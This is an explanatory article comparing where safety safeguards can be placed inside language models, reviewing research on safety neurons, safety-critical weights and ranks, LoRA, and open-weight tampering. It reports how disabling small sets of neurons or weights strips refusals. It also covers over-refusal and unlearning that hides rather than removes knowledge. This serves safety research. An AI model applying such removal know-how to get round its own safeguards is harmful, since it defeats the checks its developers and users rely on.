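# Where to place safeguards inside a large language model: neurons, weights and directions in activation space compared

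## What it means to build a safeguard into a language model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A safeguard is any part or property of a system meant to stop the model from giving harmful help or behaving harmfully. Some safeguards are outside the network, such as a filter that blocks certain questions before they reach the model. Others are inside it, and developers can build them into anything from a single unit to every number the network stores. The location affects how easily someone can remove the safeguard, how many harmless requests it blocks, and how much it damages the model's other abilities.

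### One request, from input to refusal

A thief or a driver who has lost the keys might ask a language model, "How do I get into a locked car?" The model splits the question into tokens and looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. These vectors are the initial state of the *residual stream*, which has one vector per token that every later layer reads and adds to.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which means stacks of similar layers. Each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the work of one layer as two additions (leaving out some rescaling steps):

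$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

Both blocks add to the stream rather than overwrite it, so the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and everything the blocks added. This is why researchers can sensibly ask how much one component contributed to a refusal.

The attention block moves information between tokens, using many *heads* that work in parallel. Each head computes how relevant every earlier token is to the current one, takes a weighted mixture of information from those tokens, and adds the result to the current token's vector. In the example, a head might move information about "locked" to the position of "car", so that the vector there represents a locked car.

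The feed-forward block works on each token separately, and its units are the *neurons*. In older transformers a neuron had one set of input weights. Most recent ones use a gated design called SwiGLU, which *Prox* (2026) describes as still the most widely adopted of its kind, with Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe such a neuron by three vectors. A gate vector and an input vector each measure how strongly the residual stream points in a certain direction. The neuron multiplies the two measurements, after passing the gate's through a function (Swish) that leaves large positive numbers almost alone and squashes large negative ones toward zero. The product is the neuron's activation. It scales the third vector, the output vector, and the neuron adds the result to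 the stream:

$$\text{added to the stream} = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\; w_{\text{out}}$$

A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so the same neuron can add its output vector for one request and subtract it for another. Gerstner and Schütze also compared what neurons detect with what they add, in 12 models. In the early-middle layers, many neurons add more of the direction they detect, while in later layers they tend more toward removing it. Because each neuron reads two directions and writes one, neurons and directions are less distinct as places for a safeguard than the terms suggest.

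After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. If "I'm" (as in "I'm sorry, but") scores high, a refusal will probably follow, while a high score for "First" probably leads to instructions. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Models that reason before they answer generate their reasoning the same way.

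A developer can intervene almost anywhere in a language model's computation. They can silence or amplify one neuron, edit some of the weights in a matrix, change an attention head, or retrain a whole layer. They can also add a vector to the residual stream while the model runs (*steering*), or attach a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the stream and raises an alarm without changing anything.

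### Weights and activations

A language model's *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers it stores. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every request. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes from a particular input, which last only until the answer is finished.

A toy neuron in a two-number residual stream shows the difference between weights and activations. Let its gate vector be (1, 0), its input vector (0, 3) and its output vector (1, −1). These six numbers are weights, and they are the same for both requests below. Suppose the first request brings the stream to (2, 1). The stream's dot product with the gate vector is 2, which Swish turns into about 1.76. Its dot product with the input vector is 3, and multiplying 1.76 by 3 gives an activation of about 5.3. The neuron therefore adds about (5.3, −5.3) to the stream. If the second request brings the stream to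 (−3, 1), the activation is about −0.4, and the neuron adds only about (−0.4, 0.4).

A developer can switch this neuron off by forcing its activation to zero on every run, which takes extra code alongside the model, or by setting its output vector to zero once and saving the file. In a full-sized model, those output vectors are the columns of a single matrix, as *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) explains, so permanently editing a neuron means editing its column or the matching rows in the gate and input matrices. In this toy case, zeroing the activation and zeroing the output vector have exactly the same effect on the model's output, but researchers disagree about whether this holds for the interventions used in practice.

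Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, sort the ways of adapting a trained model by what each one modifies. Fine-tuning modifies the weights, prompting modifies the input, and steering modifies the activations. They stress that an operator can switch steering off between requests, whereas fine-tuning is hard to undo. An operator who kept a copy of the original weights can, however, restore them.

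### What training changes

Most safeguards in use today come from training. In refusal training, a developer takes a model that already writes fluent text and trains it further on harmful and harmless requests, first with examples of good responses and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses and penalises bad ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what this teaches and where it falls short, using OpenAI's o3, a model trained to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent. o3 fully answered a dry technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic compound from a distance, but refused a slightly blunter request for the same information.

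For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to "safe-completions", a training method that assesses the model's answer rather than the user. During reinforcement learning, each response gets a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product $h \cdot s$. A dangerous answer gets no reward however useful it is, and a bare refusal gets little, so training pushes the model to be as helpful as the policy allows.

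Neither method specifies where in the network the new behaviour goes. The reward depends only on the output text, and the training algorithm adjusts whichever weights increase the reward. A developer who trains a safeguard into the whole network therefore does not know, without further research, whether it is spread across all the layers or depends on a few components.

*Fine-tuning* means any further training of a finished model, and customers do it as well as developers: a law firm might fine-tune on contracts. Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. For large models that is expensive, and many people use a cheaper method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It leaves the original weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ whose product serves as a correction:

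$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

Here $x$ is the matrix's input and $h$ is its output. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3, holds about 151 million weights. If $B$ is 12,288 by 4 and $A$ is 4 by 12,288, training adjusts only the roughly 98,000 weights in $B$ and $A$. $B$ starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged at first. When training ends, the developer can add $BA$ into $W_0$, and the model then runs as fast as it did before.

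Whether someone used LoRA or full fine-tuning matters for safeguards because the two methods change the weights differently. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which reports measurements from one project, found that LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning and left the model's first and last matrices unchanged. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reviews evidence that LoRA causes less forgetting of what a model already knew, though it is more sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. But *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA introduces "intruder dimensions", strong new directions in a weight matrix that bear little resemblance to those already there. Full fine-tuning did not produce them, and neither did LoRA in one run with a very high rank (2,048). A test that shows a safeguard surviving LoRA is therefore weak evidence that it would survive full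 fine-tuning.

Freezing weights may not fully protect a safeguard that depends on them. Hu and colleagues trained only attention matrices and froze the feed-forward blocks. A safety-relevant neuron in a frozen block keeps its weights, but its input comes from the residual stream, which the altered attention heads have changed, so its activation can change too.

### Who holds the weights

The value of each place depends heavily on who runs the model.

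If the developer hosts the model and users only send text, the developer can place a safeguard anywhere in the model. Users can look for prompts that get around it (*jailbreaks*), but they cannot access the weights or activations. The developer can also filter the model's inputs and outputs and fix mistakes. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

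Some hosts also let customers fine-tune models. The customer uploads examples, at least ten according to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, and the host updates the weights and runs the new model. The host keeps the weights, but the customer's data now shape them, so hosts screen for harmful content. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for GPT-4o and its contemporaries, describes two checks. The training job fails if the data contain too much harmful content. After training, an automated tester holds simulated conversations with the new model and blocks its deployment if too many answers are harmful. Such checks have limits, and Casper and colleagues note that several studies of tampering worked through this kind of service.

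OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing customers after January 6, 2027, although models they have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying model. Tinker, a Thinking Machines service that fine-tunes open-weight models, became generally available in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Tinker uses LoRA (The Decoder, *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker*), as does Microsoft's fine-tuning service (Microsoft, *Customize a model with fine-tuning*).

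Developers have much less control over an *open-weight* model, because anyone can download the weights. Whoever runs the copy can leave out an external filter, or a probe or steering vector that depends on separate code. Only safeguards in the weights themselves are certain to come with the download, and the new owner can edit those too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that safeguards on open-weight models are much easier to remove than those on closed ones. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o reversal with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month, because nobody can withdraw its existing copies.

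### Accidents and attacks

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training whether or not anyone intends it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) classifies the loss of safety through ordinary, harmless training data as an accident risk, and the deliberate removal of safeguards, which it calls tamperability, as a misuse risk.

A safeguard must meet different standards for accidental damage and deliberate attack. For a law firm fine-tuning a model on its contracts, the safeguard only has to withstand training aimed at something else, and the firm would probably be glad to test for damage and repair it. An attacker can study the safeguard first, choose a method to suit it, and try again after a failure. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper resistance can at best make removal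 harder. Tse and colleagues point out that removal is already hard for the largest models, because serving and fine-tuning them takes serious computing power and expertise, but that one successful attacker can pass the altered copy on to everyone else.

### Measuring a safeguard

Researchers compare safeguards mostly on three measures. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful test requests that the model complies with. *Over-refusal* is the refusal of harmless requests, usually given as a percentage of a test set. The set may include questions that only sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer. *General capability* is performance on tasks unrelated to the safeguard, such as tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following.

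Any of the three can mislead without the others. Suppose a developer tries four safeguards on the same model, with these invented results:

| Version of the model | Attack success rate | Over-refusal | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 60% | 2% | 70% |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Refuses any request with an alarming word | 5% | 40% | 70% |
| Answers everything with fluent nonsense | 0% | 0% | 25% |
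| Refuses most harmful requests and little else | 5% | 4% | 69% |

The version that refuses everything blocks every attack but is useless. The version that reacts to alarming words does well on the attack test, and also on the capability test, because questions about algebra and geography contain few such words. Its flaw appears only in the over-refusal column. A clumsy change to the network's internals might produce the fluent-nonsense version, which never refuses and never helps a criminal. Only the capability test shows that this model is broken (guessing yields 25% on questions with four options).

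The attack success rate depends on how the grader works. If the grader counts an attack as successful only when the answer would really help the attacker, a model that responds with nonsense scores 0%. A grader that looks for phrases like "I'm sorry" and counts everything else as compliance would give the same model 100%. Published rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies grade answers the same way.

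Requests like the one about the locked car are also difficult because they are neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless. To handle them, Yuan and colleagues sort about 9,000 prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious groups. They score safety and helpfulness separately within each group, averaging helpfulness only over the safe answers. Most research on where to place safeguards divides prompts only into harmful and harmless.

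A safeguard could be placed in single neurons, selected weights, attention heads or layers, or directions in the activations, or spread across the whole network through training. Researchers disagree about whether changing activations really differs from changing weights, whether safety has a definite location in a network, which safeguards survive fine-tuning, and how much each one reduces general capability.

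## Safeguards placed in individual neurons

Safety training does not specify where in the network the new behaviour goes, so several research groups have looked for it in trained models. They concluded that a small set of neurons is responsible for much of it. If they are right, a developer could strengthen a safeguard in minutes by training well under 1% of the model, with little risk to unrelated abilities such as algebra or French. The developer could also monitor those neurons while the model runs and check whether any fine-tuning had changed them.

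### Comparing a model before and after safety training

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models of about 7 billion parameters for the neurons whose activations changed most during safety training. They first taught each model to follow instructions, then trained it to prefer harmless answers using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This gave them a version of each model from before the safety training and one from after it.

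Unusually, their safety training left the original weights unchanged and learned multipliers that scale each neuron's activation up or down. Each neuron therefore read and wrote the same directions before and after training, so it made sense to compare its activations between the two versions of the model.

To make the comparison, the earlier version writes an answer to each prompt in a safety dataset. Both versions then read the same prompt and the same answer, so that any difference comes from the models and not from the wording. For each neuron, the researchers record the activation $a_t$ at every token of the answers and calculate a change score over all $T$ tokens:

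$$S = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(a_t^{\text{before}} - a_t^{\text{after}}\right)^2}$$

Suppose the score is computed on a single answer of three tokens. One neuron's activations are 1, 2 and 0 before safety training and 1, 5 and 0 after it, which gives a score of √(9/3), or about 1.7. Another neuron's activation is 4 on every token before training and 4.5 after, which gives a score of 0.5. The first neuron ranks higher because its activations changed more, even though the second neuron's are larger on average.

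A neuron's activation can change a lot without affecting the model's answers, so Chen and colleagues also tested for causal effects by copying activations from the safety-trained version of the model into the earlier one (*activation patching*). The safety-trained version reads the prompt, and the researchers store the activations of the top-ranked neurons. The earlier version then reads the same prompt with the stored activations in place of its own and picks the next token. The researchers add that token to the text and repeat the procedure. Updating the activations at every token lets them evaluate a complete answer, whereas older patching experiments usually looked only at the next token.

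Chen and colleagues found that patching about 20,000 neurons recovered over 90% of the trained model's safety performance. Those neurons make up 5.7% of the total in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. Patching 20,000 random neurons, with the same number in each layer, had no effect.

The 90% figure depends on the test and on how it is calculated. A separate model gave each answer a cost score, where lower means safer. The scores below are for BeaverTails, the dataset behind the 90% figure, and HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The last column, calculated from the scores, gives the share of the improvement from safety training that the patch restored.

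| Model and test | Before safety training | Before, with patch | After safety training | Improvement restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, BeaverTails | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| Mistral, BeaverTails | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| Gemma, BeaverTails | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |
| Llama 2, HarmBench | 5.0 | −8.0 | −11.0 | 81% |
| Mistral, HarmBench | 3.7 | −4.3 | −6.1 | 82% |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 1.0 | −8.1 | −11.9 | 71% |

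On HarmBench the patch restored between 71% and 82%, which is still a lot for one neuron in twenty, and the models' ability to predict ordinary text barely declined. But the training method put multipliers only in the feed-forward blocks, so the attention heads could not learn anything. The experiment therefore shows that safety training confined to neurons relies on a small share of them, but not that ordinary safety training, which can change every weight, would also place its safeguards in neurons.

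Patching is also useful only as a test, because it requires running the safety-trained model alongside, and anyone who has that model could use it instead. Chen and colleagues built a more practical safeguard, a small classifier that reads the safety neurons before the model answers and triggers a refusal if it predicts harmful content.

### Neurons that safety and helpfulness share

Developers have long noticed that making a model safer tends to make it less helpful, a tradeoff known as the *alignment tax*. Chen and colleagues think shared neurons may explain it. When they searched for helpfulness neurons in the same way, many of the top ones were neurons they had already found for safety. The top neurons for other abilities, such as reasoning, were different. Setting the shared neurons to the activations produced by helpfulness training made the models less safe, and setting them to those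 produced by safety training made the models less helpful. On this account, the two goals conflict because they require different activations in the same neurons.

The overlap between safety neurons and helpfulness neurons suggests that a neuron-level safeguard is less likely to damage a model's reasoning. It also makes over-refusal harder to avoid, because adjusting these neurons toward safety moves them away from helpfulness. Style may explain part of the overlap. Training for harmlessness and training for helpfulness both change an answer's tone and length, so neurons that control style would score highly in both searches.

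### Training only the safety neurons

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, went further by installing a safeguard in the neurons they found. They define "neuron" more broadly, as any single row or column of a weight matrix, including the matrices in attention blocks. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 77% of their safety neurons were in attention blocks, which Chen and colleagues did not search.

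Their search needs only one model. For a harmful request $x$, they ask how much a layer's output $h(x)$ would change without neuron $N$:

$$\text{importance}(N, x) = \lVert h_{\setminus N}(x) - h(x) \rVert_2$$

Here $h_{\setminus N}(x)$ is the output with the neuron switched off, and the double bars mean the length of the difference. For a unit in a feed-forward block, this is just the length of the vector that it adds. The toy neuron from the previous section added about (5.3, −5.3) to the stream for one request and (−0.4, 0.4) for another, so its importance would be about 7.5 for the first and 0.6 for the second. Zhao and colleagues set a threshold and keep only the neurons that exceed it for every harmful request in their collection. With a threshold of 1, the toy neuron would not qualify. (Switching off millions of neurons one at a time would take far too long, so they use a faster calculation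 that handles many in parallel.)

The rule could also select neurons that handle English grammar, since these could be important for every harmful request too. To test this, Zhao and colleagues disabled the safety neurons, about 0.5% of the total, in three models and measured how often each complied with harmful requests. The average attack success rate rose from 4.2% to 87.2% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 19.0% to 82.8% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 36.7% to 86.5% in Mistral-7B-Instruct. Disabling the same number of random neurons raised it by at most three points. Average scores on a knowledge test and a maths test fell by between one and three points, so the models mostly retained their ability in school subjects without the safety neurons. The attack success rates came from a keyword grader, which can count nonsense as compliance, but a model producing nonsense would probably have failed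 the maths test.

Zhao and colleagues' method for strengthening a safeguard, Safety Neuron Tuning or *SN-Tune*, is ordinary fine-tuning with most of the model locked. They collected 50 documents in which a model refuses harmful questions, trained on them once, and blocked every update to weights outside the safety neurons. This took two minutes for each of the two models below, and they then attacked the models with plain harmful requests and three automated jailbreak methods:

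| Model | Average attack success, before | After SN-Tune | Knowledge test, before | After SN-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 65.5% | 2.0% | 65.2% | 67.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 70.8% | 4.5% | 58.6% | 59.5% |

For comparison, circuit breaking, which retrains a model's internal representations of harmful content, took more than 20 minutes per model and brought the attack success rates down to 3.0% and 10.0%. SN-Tune also worked on base models, which have had no safety training. The base version of Llama-3-8B complied with every harmful request before SN-Tune and with 13.5% of them afterwards.

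These results are striking for 50 documents, but they call for caution. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's maths score rose from 63.2% to 69.6%, and there is no obvious reason why training on refusals should improve maths. The capability tests may be noisy by several points, in which case they could also hide a loss of that size. The comparison also doesn't measure over-refusal. Training only on refusals might teach a model to refuse too much, and a model that had started refusing harmless questions about chemicals or knives could still get these scores.

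All of these models date from 2023 and 2024. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, found much the same pattern in newer models that accept both images and text, including Qwen3-VL-8B. To address the grammar problem, they ranked feed-forward neurons by how much each adds to the stream on harmful inputs, ranked them again on harmless inputs, and removed from the first list any neuron that also ranked high on the second.

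Switching off the neurons that were left in the Qwen model raised the attack success rate from 20% to 58% on requests where the harm was mainly in the text, and from 31% to 51% where it was mainly in the image. The model scored 69.2% on a multilingual maths test, the same as when Shi and colleagues switched off random neurons. Training the safety neurons, which meant updating under 0.03% of the model's parameters, made it safer than training an equal number of random ones. So the basic finding has held up in more recent models, although 58% is well short of the near-total collapse that Zhao and colleagues saw. The remaining refusals must depend on something else in the network.

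Zhao and colleagues searched for safety neurons separately in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese, and the sets for any two languages typically overlapped by less than 30%. They conclude that safety does not transfer between languages. Shi and colleagues studied ten languages and found moderate overlap, with some transfer to languages they had not trained on. Either way, a developer who finds and trains safety neurons only in English should not expect full protection in Thai.

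### Protecting the neurons during later training

A safeguard that occupies half a percent of a model is easy to install, but ordinary fine-tuning can damage it by accident. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this happens because some safety neurons are also *foundation neurons*, which the model needs for general tasks. When a customer fine-tunes the model on, say, school maths problems, the training adjusts foundation neurons, including some that are also safety neurons.

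Their remedy, *RSN-Tune* (the R is for robust), first identifies the safety neurons and the foundation neurons, then runs safety training only on safety neurons that are not also foundation neurons. Later training should then be less likely to alter the safeguard. Zhao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on GSM8K, a set of harmless school maths problems. After that fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a harm score of 41.0 without RSN-Tune and 26.0 with it. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the scores were 79.0 and 41.0.

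Separating the safety neurons from the foundation neurons clearly helps, and the models still learned the maths. But 26 and 41 are poor scores for models that were only fine-tuned on arithmetic, so overlap between the two groups is probably only part of the reason why fine-tuning damages safety. Changes in earlier layers can also disrupt a neuron whose own weights stay the same. The test covers only accidental damage, and RSN-Tune does not stop an attacker from updating the safety neurons directly.

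SafeNeuron, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach to SN-Tune. It finds the existing safety neurons and freezes them during further safety training, so the training has to build safe behaviour in other neurons. The aim is for the model to remain safe even if someone disables the original set. This redundancy is a natural response to experiments in which switching off a fraction of a percent of the model removes most of its refusals. It offers less protection against fine-tuning, which can change all the neurons at once.

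The name "SafeNeuron" can be confusing because a later evaluation uses it for Zhao and colleagues' method. Readers can tell which method a score refers to by checking whether the safety neurons were trained or frozen.

### Whether a neuron has one job

The usual objection to working on neurons is that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an early image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. If language models are like that, a neuron that helps a model refuse questions about explosives might also help it with French recipes, and any change to the neuron would affect both. The standard explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses each neuron to represent several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore gave up on neurons and trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to re-express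 the activations as a much longer list of cleaner features.

In late 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire challenged this view. In the October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that earlier researchers misread the evidence for superposition. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata now estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (each neuron has two, its positive and negative activations) have one main function.

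Cammarata says that many apparently unrelated jobs turn out to be connected. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata treats the 90% figure as a rough guide, since it depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer numbers for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each layer of such a model has many small feed-forward blocks (the experts), and a router sends each token to a few of them. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations at each step increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the rest.

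Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does, then tested the descriptions. A model given a neuron's description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. This test was fairly easy because the alternatives were random passages, which usually have nothing to do with the neuron's subject. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description alone. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

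The most useful of these findings for a safeguard may be that a neuron has most of its influence when it fires strongly. A developer could intervene only when the neuron's activation exceeds a threshold, and leave alone the weak firings, which are harder to describe.

Two posts of November 23, 2026 from the Anthropic Fellows Program, which funds outside researchers to work on AI safety, support the same side. The first, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. By that standard, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, fires for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the New Testament, but it adds "John" both times, for John the Ripper and for the author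 of the fourth Gospel.

The John neuron also shows that a neuron with a clear meaning can still be a poor place for a safeguard. A developer who silenced it to stop the model recommending the tool might also make the model worse at naming the evangelist. Silencing it might also have little effect on either answer, since Shone and Dunlap found that you usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong.

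### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) had either an AI agent or a simple similarity search pick neurons in open-weight models. They based the selection on the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions and what the neuron adds to the output. They then used these neurons for two jobs that developers usually give to trained tools.

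The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer who already has labelled examples should therefore train a classifier. The neurons are more useful when a new kind of misuse appears and nobody has collected examples of it yet.

Shone and Dunlap steered models by taking the fixed vector that a neuron writes and adding it to the residual stream themselves. This changed behaviour about as well as trained methods did. It effectively treats the neuron as a direction, which a developer can use whether or not the neuron fires. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, and provided evidence that most of the unlearning methods studied hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it.

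### How many neurons a larger model needs

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire published on November 28, 2026, points out that the companion paper's sparsity figures come from a single model. The reply applies a similar test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It counts how many neurons a model must keep active for each token to hold the rise in prediction error to the same 2.9%.

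Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose about twentyfold. inneratom-ai also disputes the figure for Goodfire's own model. Tigges and colleagues left one expert that processes every token out of their test. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, or 12% under a more efficient ranking, compared with the 7.8% they reported. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent tidiness came from the router, which sorts the tokens before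 the neurons receive them.

The reply does not contradict the claim that most neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. Even if each neuron had one clear job, a model could still need 286,000 of them to predict one token. A safeguard that used that many neurons would be hard to inspect by hand. However, the measurements are of general text prediction, and refusing a harmful request may need far fewer neurons than predicting any possible next word.

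The safety studies don't establish whether the number of safety neurons grows with the model. Chen, Zhao, Shi and their colleagues all worked on models with between 7 and 13 billion parameters. It is even less clear whether their results extend to the leading companies' models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that nobody outside those companies knows whether Goodfire's techniques apply to their unpublished architectures.

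## Safeguards placed in selected weights, attention heads or layers

A safeguard could depend on a few weights in each of many neurons, or on a whole attention head or block of neighbouring layers. A single feed-forward neuron in Llama-2-7B has about 12,000 weights. Researchers have searched at each of these scales for a *safety region*, a subset of the weights that is responsible for safe behaviour. If a model has one, a developer could freeze it while a customer fine-tunes the rest of the model, or repair it afterwards.

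### Scoring single weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) began this line of work in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They borrowed from pruning, which makes a network smaller by deleting the weights that score lowest for usefulness. They scored each weight twice, once for refusing harmful requests and once for ordinary tasks. They calculated the refusal scores from 420 harmful instructions and Llama-2-7B-chat's answers to them, and the ordinary-task scores from a general set of instructions and answers after filtering out anything related to safety.

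The main score, SNIP, estimates how much the model's *loss* would change if a weight were set to zero. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how improbable the recorded answer is under the model.

$$I(W_{ij}) = \text{average over examples of } \left|\, W_{ij} \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}} \right|$$

The derivative is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Setting a weight to zero moves it by its whole value, so multiplying the weight by the derivative approximates the total effect on the loss. A weight of 0.5 with a derivative of 0.2 scores 0.1, while a weight of 2 with a derivative of 0.001 scores only 0.002, even though it is four times as large. Wei and colleagues also tried a simpler score, Wanda, which multiplies the size of a weight by the overall size of the inputs it receives. Wanda measures the effect on the layer's output instead of on the final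 answer.

As with neurons, a high score on refusals may only reflect ordinary language ability. Refusing a request for five steps to commit fraud, for instance, takes grammar as well as the recognition that fraud is illegal. Wei and colleagues therefore kept only the weights that ranked high for safety and did not rank high for ordinary work, an operation they call *set difference*. With four weights and invented scores, it works like this:

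| Weight | Score on refusals | Score on ordinary work | Safety-critical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.100 | 0.120 | No, the model needs it for everything |
| B | 0.090 | 0.001 | Yes |
| C | 0.002 | 0.110 | No |
| D | 0.001 | 0.002 | No, it hardly matters at all |

To test the selection, they set the weights like B to zero in Llama-2-7B-chat, a 2023 model with extensive safety training. Removing fewer than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate from about zero to over 90%. The model's average accuracy on six tests of language and reasoning stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 for the intact model. When they skipped the subtraction and removed the weights with the highest safety scores, the model also stopped refusing, but its accuracy fell to about 0.35.

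That comparison is the best argument for set difference. Guessing would score about 0.375 on this mix of two-option and four-option questions, so a model that scores 0.35 is broken, and we can learn nothing about safety from its loss of refusals. But a model that falls from 0.58 to just above 0.5 has lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing, so the weights that Wei and colleagues isolated are mostly, but not entirely, specific to safety. The team also measured attack success with a keyword grader.

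Wei and colleagues use "neuron" for a single weight, so their 3% figure is not comparable with the 0.5% of rows and columns that Zhao and colleagues found. Although 3% is a small share of this model, it is still about 200 million weights.

### Splitting a matrix by what it outputs

A weight matrix can also be divided into *ranks*, simple pieces that each write along one direction. Wei and colleagues' method for this, ActSVD, starts by recording a matrix's outputs while the model processes a set of answers. A standard decomposition then finds the directions that account for most of the output. If the matrix $U$ holds the leading directions, then

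$$\widehat{W} = UU^{\top}W$$

is the part of the weight matrix $W$ that writes along them. The product $\Pi = UU^{\top}$ is a projection: it keeps whatever lies along the chosen directions and discards the rest.

Wei and colleagues computed one projection from refusals ($\Pi^s$) and another from ordinary answers ($\Pi^u$), and combined them to isolate the part that matters only for safety:

$$\Delta W = (I - \Pi^u)\,\Pi^s\, W$$

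$\Pi^s$ is applied first and keeps what the matrix contributes to refusals. $(I - \Pi^u)$ then removes anything that the matrix also contributes to ordinary answers. Suppose a matrix with two outputs contributes to refusals along (1, 1) and to ordinary answers along (1, 0). Removing the ordinary direction from (1, 1) leaves (0, 1), and only that remainder counts as safety-critical.

Removing ranks gave a cleaner result than removing single weights. In one setting, removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks in each matrix (under 2.5%) made the model comply with 71% of plain harmful requests, and its average accuracy was still 0.58. The subtraction was essential here too, because without it, removing only the top safety rank cut accuracy to 0.38.

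Sparse safety regions make a model less robust, because a small amount of damage to them can remove most of its refusals. Wei and colleagues found that freezing the region during later training gave little protection. They had more success deleting the weights with the *lowest* safety scores, which made the model slightly harder to jailbreak, whereas deleting the same share of weights at random made it less safe and less accurate.

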